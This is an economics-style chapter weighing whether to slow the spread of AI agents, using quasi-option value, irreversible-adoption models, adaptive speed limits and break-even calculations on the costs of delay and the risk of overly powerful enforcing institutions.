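### Keeping a choice open

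In the two-clock model, waiting helps only because people build institutions in the meantime, but it can also help because people learn. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development, such as building on a wilderness. If the value of the wilderness is uncertain but will become clearer with time, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, called *quasi-option value*, because the owner can still choose either way later.

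Suppose a government is deciding whether to let AI agents spread freely. In the first period they would bring a benefit of 10. In the second they are equally likely to turn out good, bringing a benefit of 50, or bad, causing a loss of 60. If the government lets them spread now and can't recall them, it expects 10 + 25 − 30 = 5. If it waits until it learns which kind they are and lets only good ones spread, it gives up the 10 but expects 25. A government that overlooked the chance to learn by waiting would compare 5 with the zero it gets from never allowing agents, and would let them spread at once.

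| Situation | Spread now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| No recall, and the evidence arrives anyway | 5 | 25 |
| Recall is possible | 35 | 25 |
| No recall, and the evidence comes only from use | 5 | 0 |

Waiting is best only in the first row. If recall is possible, the government can earn the 10 and still withdraw bad agents. If only use produces evidence, a government that waits learns nothing. In its treatment of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD names the same three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

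The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI agents. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not development went ahead. Laboratory tests and simulated markets provide some information about agents before they spread, but people may learn what happens when millions of agents compete for rival owners only once it is happening. Gans (2024) studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. When people learn about harms mainly through use, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if adoption is reversible.

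A government could allow AI agents but cap their number, keeping it small enough to recall them and large enough to study them. This would produce some of the income and much of the evidence that unlimited agents would. Option value is therefore a better argument for a cap than for a complete halt.

### Slower adoption when harms are irreversible

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. A disaster does more harm if the technology is more capable. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

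A sector should adopt the new technology when its immediate yearly gain exceeds μλη times the loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back.

Suppose a sector's new technology already produces 20 percent more than the old one but would do harm worth twice its output after a disaster. The old technology improves by 1 percent a year and the new one by 3 percent, and society discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes ten years on average to arrive. If the sector has a 50 percent chance of being stuck with the new technology, it should wait about nine years before adopting it. If the chance is only 10 percent, it should adopt at once.

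Faster progress can be a reason to wait longer. If the new technology improves by 4 percent a year instead of 3, the recommended wait grows from nine years to about twelve. At the higher rate, the harm after a disaster also grows faster, and a few years' delay loses a smaller share of the benefit because more of it lies in the distant future.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual and usually slow at first. Firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the harm. Sector-specific taxes could correct this. Where such taxes are impractical, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

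The model assumes that learning doesn't depend on how many sectors adopt, so it describes the first row of the option value table. It also treats a year without a disaster as evidence that the risk is lower, which is reasonable for disasters that are obvious when they happen but much less so for selection. In the earlier example, a trait that would eventually take over was present in only 9 percent of agents after 24 generations. Regulators who followed the model's rule would have been reassured by those generations and relaxed their limits while the trait spread.

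In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn about a technology both from using it and from the passage of time. They study a regulator facing a firm that may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The regulator gets the best worst-case outcome from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can grow in each period and changes as evidence arrives. When there are finitely many possible levels of technology, it is the only policy with that outcome that the regulator will never have reason to abandon partway. By contrast, good news in the third year of a fixed ten-year ban would tempt the regulator to end it.

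Koh and Sanguanmoo briefly extend the model to cover institutions. In their extension, a dangerous technology can become safe as laws and safety research catch up, but this happens more slowly the larger the technology has grown. Slowing down therefore gives institutions time to develop, as well as knowledge. This is very close to the argument for slowing AI, and their speed limit resembles a cap on agents that rises only as inspectors learn to trace them. But the model assumes, without evidence, that institutions catch up more easily at small scale. It also has only one firm and one regulator, so it leaves out the rival governments that make the problem so hard.

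### What delay costs

The greatest harm from delay may be deaths that advanced AI could have prevented. About 170,000 people die each day, according to Bostrom, or about 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent all these deaths, a two-year delay would lead to 124 million more deaths. This is an upper limit, because many new treatments need long trials and Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates. A rule that limited commercial agents but exempted medical research would also lead to far fewer deaths than a halt to all advanced AI.

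Delay would cost income too. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year. If agents would add one percentage point to annual growth, a two-year halt would leave output about 2 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The world would lose about $2.3 trillion a year, or $280 per person, until output caught up. The one-point figure is only an assumption, and competition that selects for harmful agents might also reduce income later.

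Some people would lose more from delay than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off therefore has a reason to prefer a shorter delay.

During a slowdown, a pandemic or nuclear war could still happen, and criminals could still misuse existing AI. More advanced AI might have helped prevent some of these disasters. If such dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance per year of destroying civilisation, ten more years of exposure adds up to a risk of about 1 percent. That risk counts against delay only to the extent that advanced AI would have removed it.

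A slowdown can also give an advantage to less careful developers. Bostrom warns that work might move underground or to less cooperative states, and that a national security exemption could push it into the military. In the three-stage model, if some owners ignore a ten-year halt and agents spread at a tenth of their normal rate, the chance that institutions come first is 37 percent, compared with 47 percent if everyone complies. Those agents would also belong to the owners least willing to obey rules.

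Delay also prolongs the existing competition. Selection continues under a cap. In the earlier example, with a new generation each month, the unwanted trait would spread to almost the whole capped population within ten years. Inspectors could still recall those agents, which is the main advantage of a cap, but they would have to check agents for unwanted traits as well as count them. A compute overhang could also make the competition more dangerous if the agreement failed.

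A temporary halt might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The people in charge may be fairly young and healthy, so that waiting suits them, and others like them may replace them as they age. He thinks rivalry would usually prevent endless postponement, but worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. A slowdown has to bind every major power and also be temporary, but an agreement strong enough to bind them all leaves no competitor able to end it.

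### Institutions that become too strong

The institutions themselves could cause lasting harm. In his 2005 paper, Bostrom describes several ways a divided world limits the damage from bad government. A badly run state may fall behind its neighbours, lose its people to them, learn from their success or be invaded. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so none of these would happen to it. With good enough surveillance and control over its subjects' minds, it might last forever.

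Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate safely. It would have no competitors to fall behind, and avoiding all change is easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. Assadi also cites a milder worry from the economist Robin Hanson, that a world government without competitors might slowly decay, as old firms and legal systems often do.

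An institution that enforces a delay must be able to detect violations everywhere and may have to punish a major power. These requirements bring it closer to a singleton, a single authority over the whole world, although a treaty body that inspects data centres is still far from one. Inspectors who trace agents to their owners could also help a government trace its critics. If the institution also decided which agents may exist, whoever controlled it could favour agents that served them.

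Designers can reduce the danger by limiting the institution's powers. An inspectorate that could find and stop agents, but could not read their users' messages or decide what the agents were for, would be less useful to a tyrant. Separate national inspectors who check one another's results would be harder to capture than a single agency. But these protections weaken the institution, which leaves more room for selection to continue. Assadi thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising than world government, partly for this reason.

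He also suggests measuring the problem's tractability as the chance of losing most of the future's value to competition if nobody tries to prevent it, minus the chance if people make the best effort they reasonably can. He expects the difference to be small, since people who think competition shapes history should doubt their ability to redirect it. A large danger therefore justifies a delay with serious downsides only if the delay would reduce that danger.

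### The break-even condition

Let V be the value of the future if institutions come first and W its value if agents come first. Without a delay, institutions come first with probability p, so the expected value is pV + (1 − p)W. A delay raises this probability by Δp and costs C, so the expected value becomes (p + Δp)V + (1 − p − Δp)W − C. Subtracting one from the other shows that delay is worthwhile when

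Δp × (V − W) > C.

A delay is worthwhile only if the increase in the probability that institutions mature in time, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds the cost of the delay. The original probability doesn't affect this condition, so someone who thinks institutions will almost certainly be late has no more reason to support a delay than someone who thinks the timing will be close, unless they also disagree about how much the delay would change the odds.

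The expected gain from having institutions mature before agents proliferate may be much smaller than the loss if things go wrong. Suppose competition among agents has a 30 percent chance of going permanently wrong if agents come first and a 5 percent chance if institutions do, and that going wrong destroys half the value of the future. Having institutions come first then lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, which is worth 12.5 percent of the future's value.

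The gain from delay depends on how safe the institutions are as well as how soon they arrive, so the calculation should include the danger of a bad singleton. If strong institutions had a further 15 percent chance of going wrong in some equally bad way, such as tyranny, the stake would fall from 12.5 to 5 percent. If institutions were as likely to go wrong as competition, nothing would be at stake, and a delay with any downside would be a mistake.

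### People now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most detailed attempt to work out how long a delay of superintelligence would be best for people alive today. In its simplest version, these people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it succeeds and cures ageing. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

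Waiting becomes worthwhile when it makes the launch safer. Bostrom calculates that if safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, people should wait about eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 percent. The longest delays are justified when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless.

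These results depend heavily on the assumed death rate. In the model, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after the launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent, which corresponds to an average of 40 years of life left. But at 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, because most people with 40 years left will not die soon. With the lower rate, the acceptable risk in the 20 percent example falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and the recommended wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

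The length of the wait also depends on people's preferences. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it immediately. In other versions of the model, he adjusts for this reluctance and for people who care less about distant years. If they discount future years by 3 percent annually, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. He writes that he is 58 and that the race to superintelligence affects his own chance of reaching 65. Even someone who doesn't care about future generations can therefore reject Bostrom's conclusion if they expect AI to be more dangerous or safety work to be more useful.

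Bostrom's argument for short pauses concerns technical safety and may not apply to institutions. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first few months after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In the three-stage model, institutions achieve the least in their early years. A pause of a few months might therefore achieve much of what delay can do for alignment research but hardly any of what it can do for a treaty.

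The break-even condition shows what people now alive would need to believe to favour delay. In the least favourable case for delay, halting the spread of agents postpones the cure for ageing by the same length of time. The present population then loses a share of the future's value roughly equal to the share of people who die while waiting. The last two columns divide this loss by the rise in probability from the two-clock model.

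| Length of halt | People now alive who die meanwhile | Stake needed, one step | Stake needed, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.5% | 14% | 31% |
| Ten years | 7.3% | 18% | 17% |

With a stake of 12.5 percent, a person who considers only people now alive should reject both the two-year and the ten-year halt. With a stake of 20 percent, the same person should accept the ten-year halt, but should accept the two-year halt only if institutions need one stage rather than three. A long delay can be justified when a short one is not, because it gives the institution enough time to become useful.

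The risk that the halt never ends could outweigh all of this. A 5 percent chance of a permanent ban would raise the expected loss from a two-year halt to about 6.5 percent of the future's value. In the three-stage model, the halt raises the chance that institutions come first by less than 5 percentage points, so it would not be worthwhile even if the future's entire value depended on their coming first.

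### The far future

People who care equally about everyone who may ever live reach a different answer. If civilisation could last a billion years at a steady level, a ten-year delay would take up one hundred-millionth of that time. Deaths during the delay are still tragedies, but they are a tiny part of the total. The delay matters mainly for how it changes the chance of a good long-run future, so its main downside is the risk that something else destroys civilisation first.

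In the three-stage model, a ten-year halt raises the chance that institutions come first by 42 percentage points. With a stake of 12.5 percent, this increases the expected value of the future by about 5 percent, while the 0.1 percent yearly risk assumed earlier reduces it by about 1 percent over the ten years. A two-year halt raises the expected value by about 0.6 percent and lowers it by 0.2 percent. Someone focused on the far future should therefore accept both halts, but someone focused on people now alive should reject both, given the same stake and timing assumptions.

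*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) studies the trade-off between the risk of launching AI and the other risks that build up before the launch. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the rate of background risk. Before then, waiting another year reduces the launch risk by more than it adds in background risk.

Applying such a rule one year at a time could mislead a government that was building institutions. If the background risk were 0.3 percent a year, the first year of a halt would gain only about 0.26 percent in the three-stage model, so the government would never begin. Yet the full ten years would gain about 5 percent, against 3 percent in background risk. A government has to judge a slowdown meant to let institutions mature over its full length, and needs some confidence that its successors will continue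 it.

People who care about the far future do not always have reason to favour delay. If institutions were no safer than competition, they would bear the background risk during the delay for no gain. They also have the most to fear from a stable tyranny. They should therefore care more about who would control the institution a slowdown produces than about how many years the slowdown lasts.

Binder also observes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk from AI than would be best for humanity. Leaders may think this way, and voters may reasonably put their own families first, so a slowdown justified only by its benefits to the far future is unlikely to last. Exempting medical research could make a slowdown easier to accept. If a ten-year cap on other agents postponed new treatments by only a quarter as much as a full halt, the loss to people now alive would fall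 from 7.3 to about 1.8 percent, and the stake they needed would fall to about 4 percent. With a stake of 12.5 percent, both people who care only about those now alive and people who care about the far future should then accept the cap.
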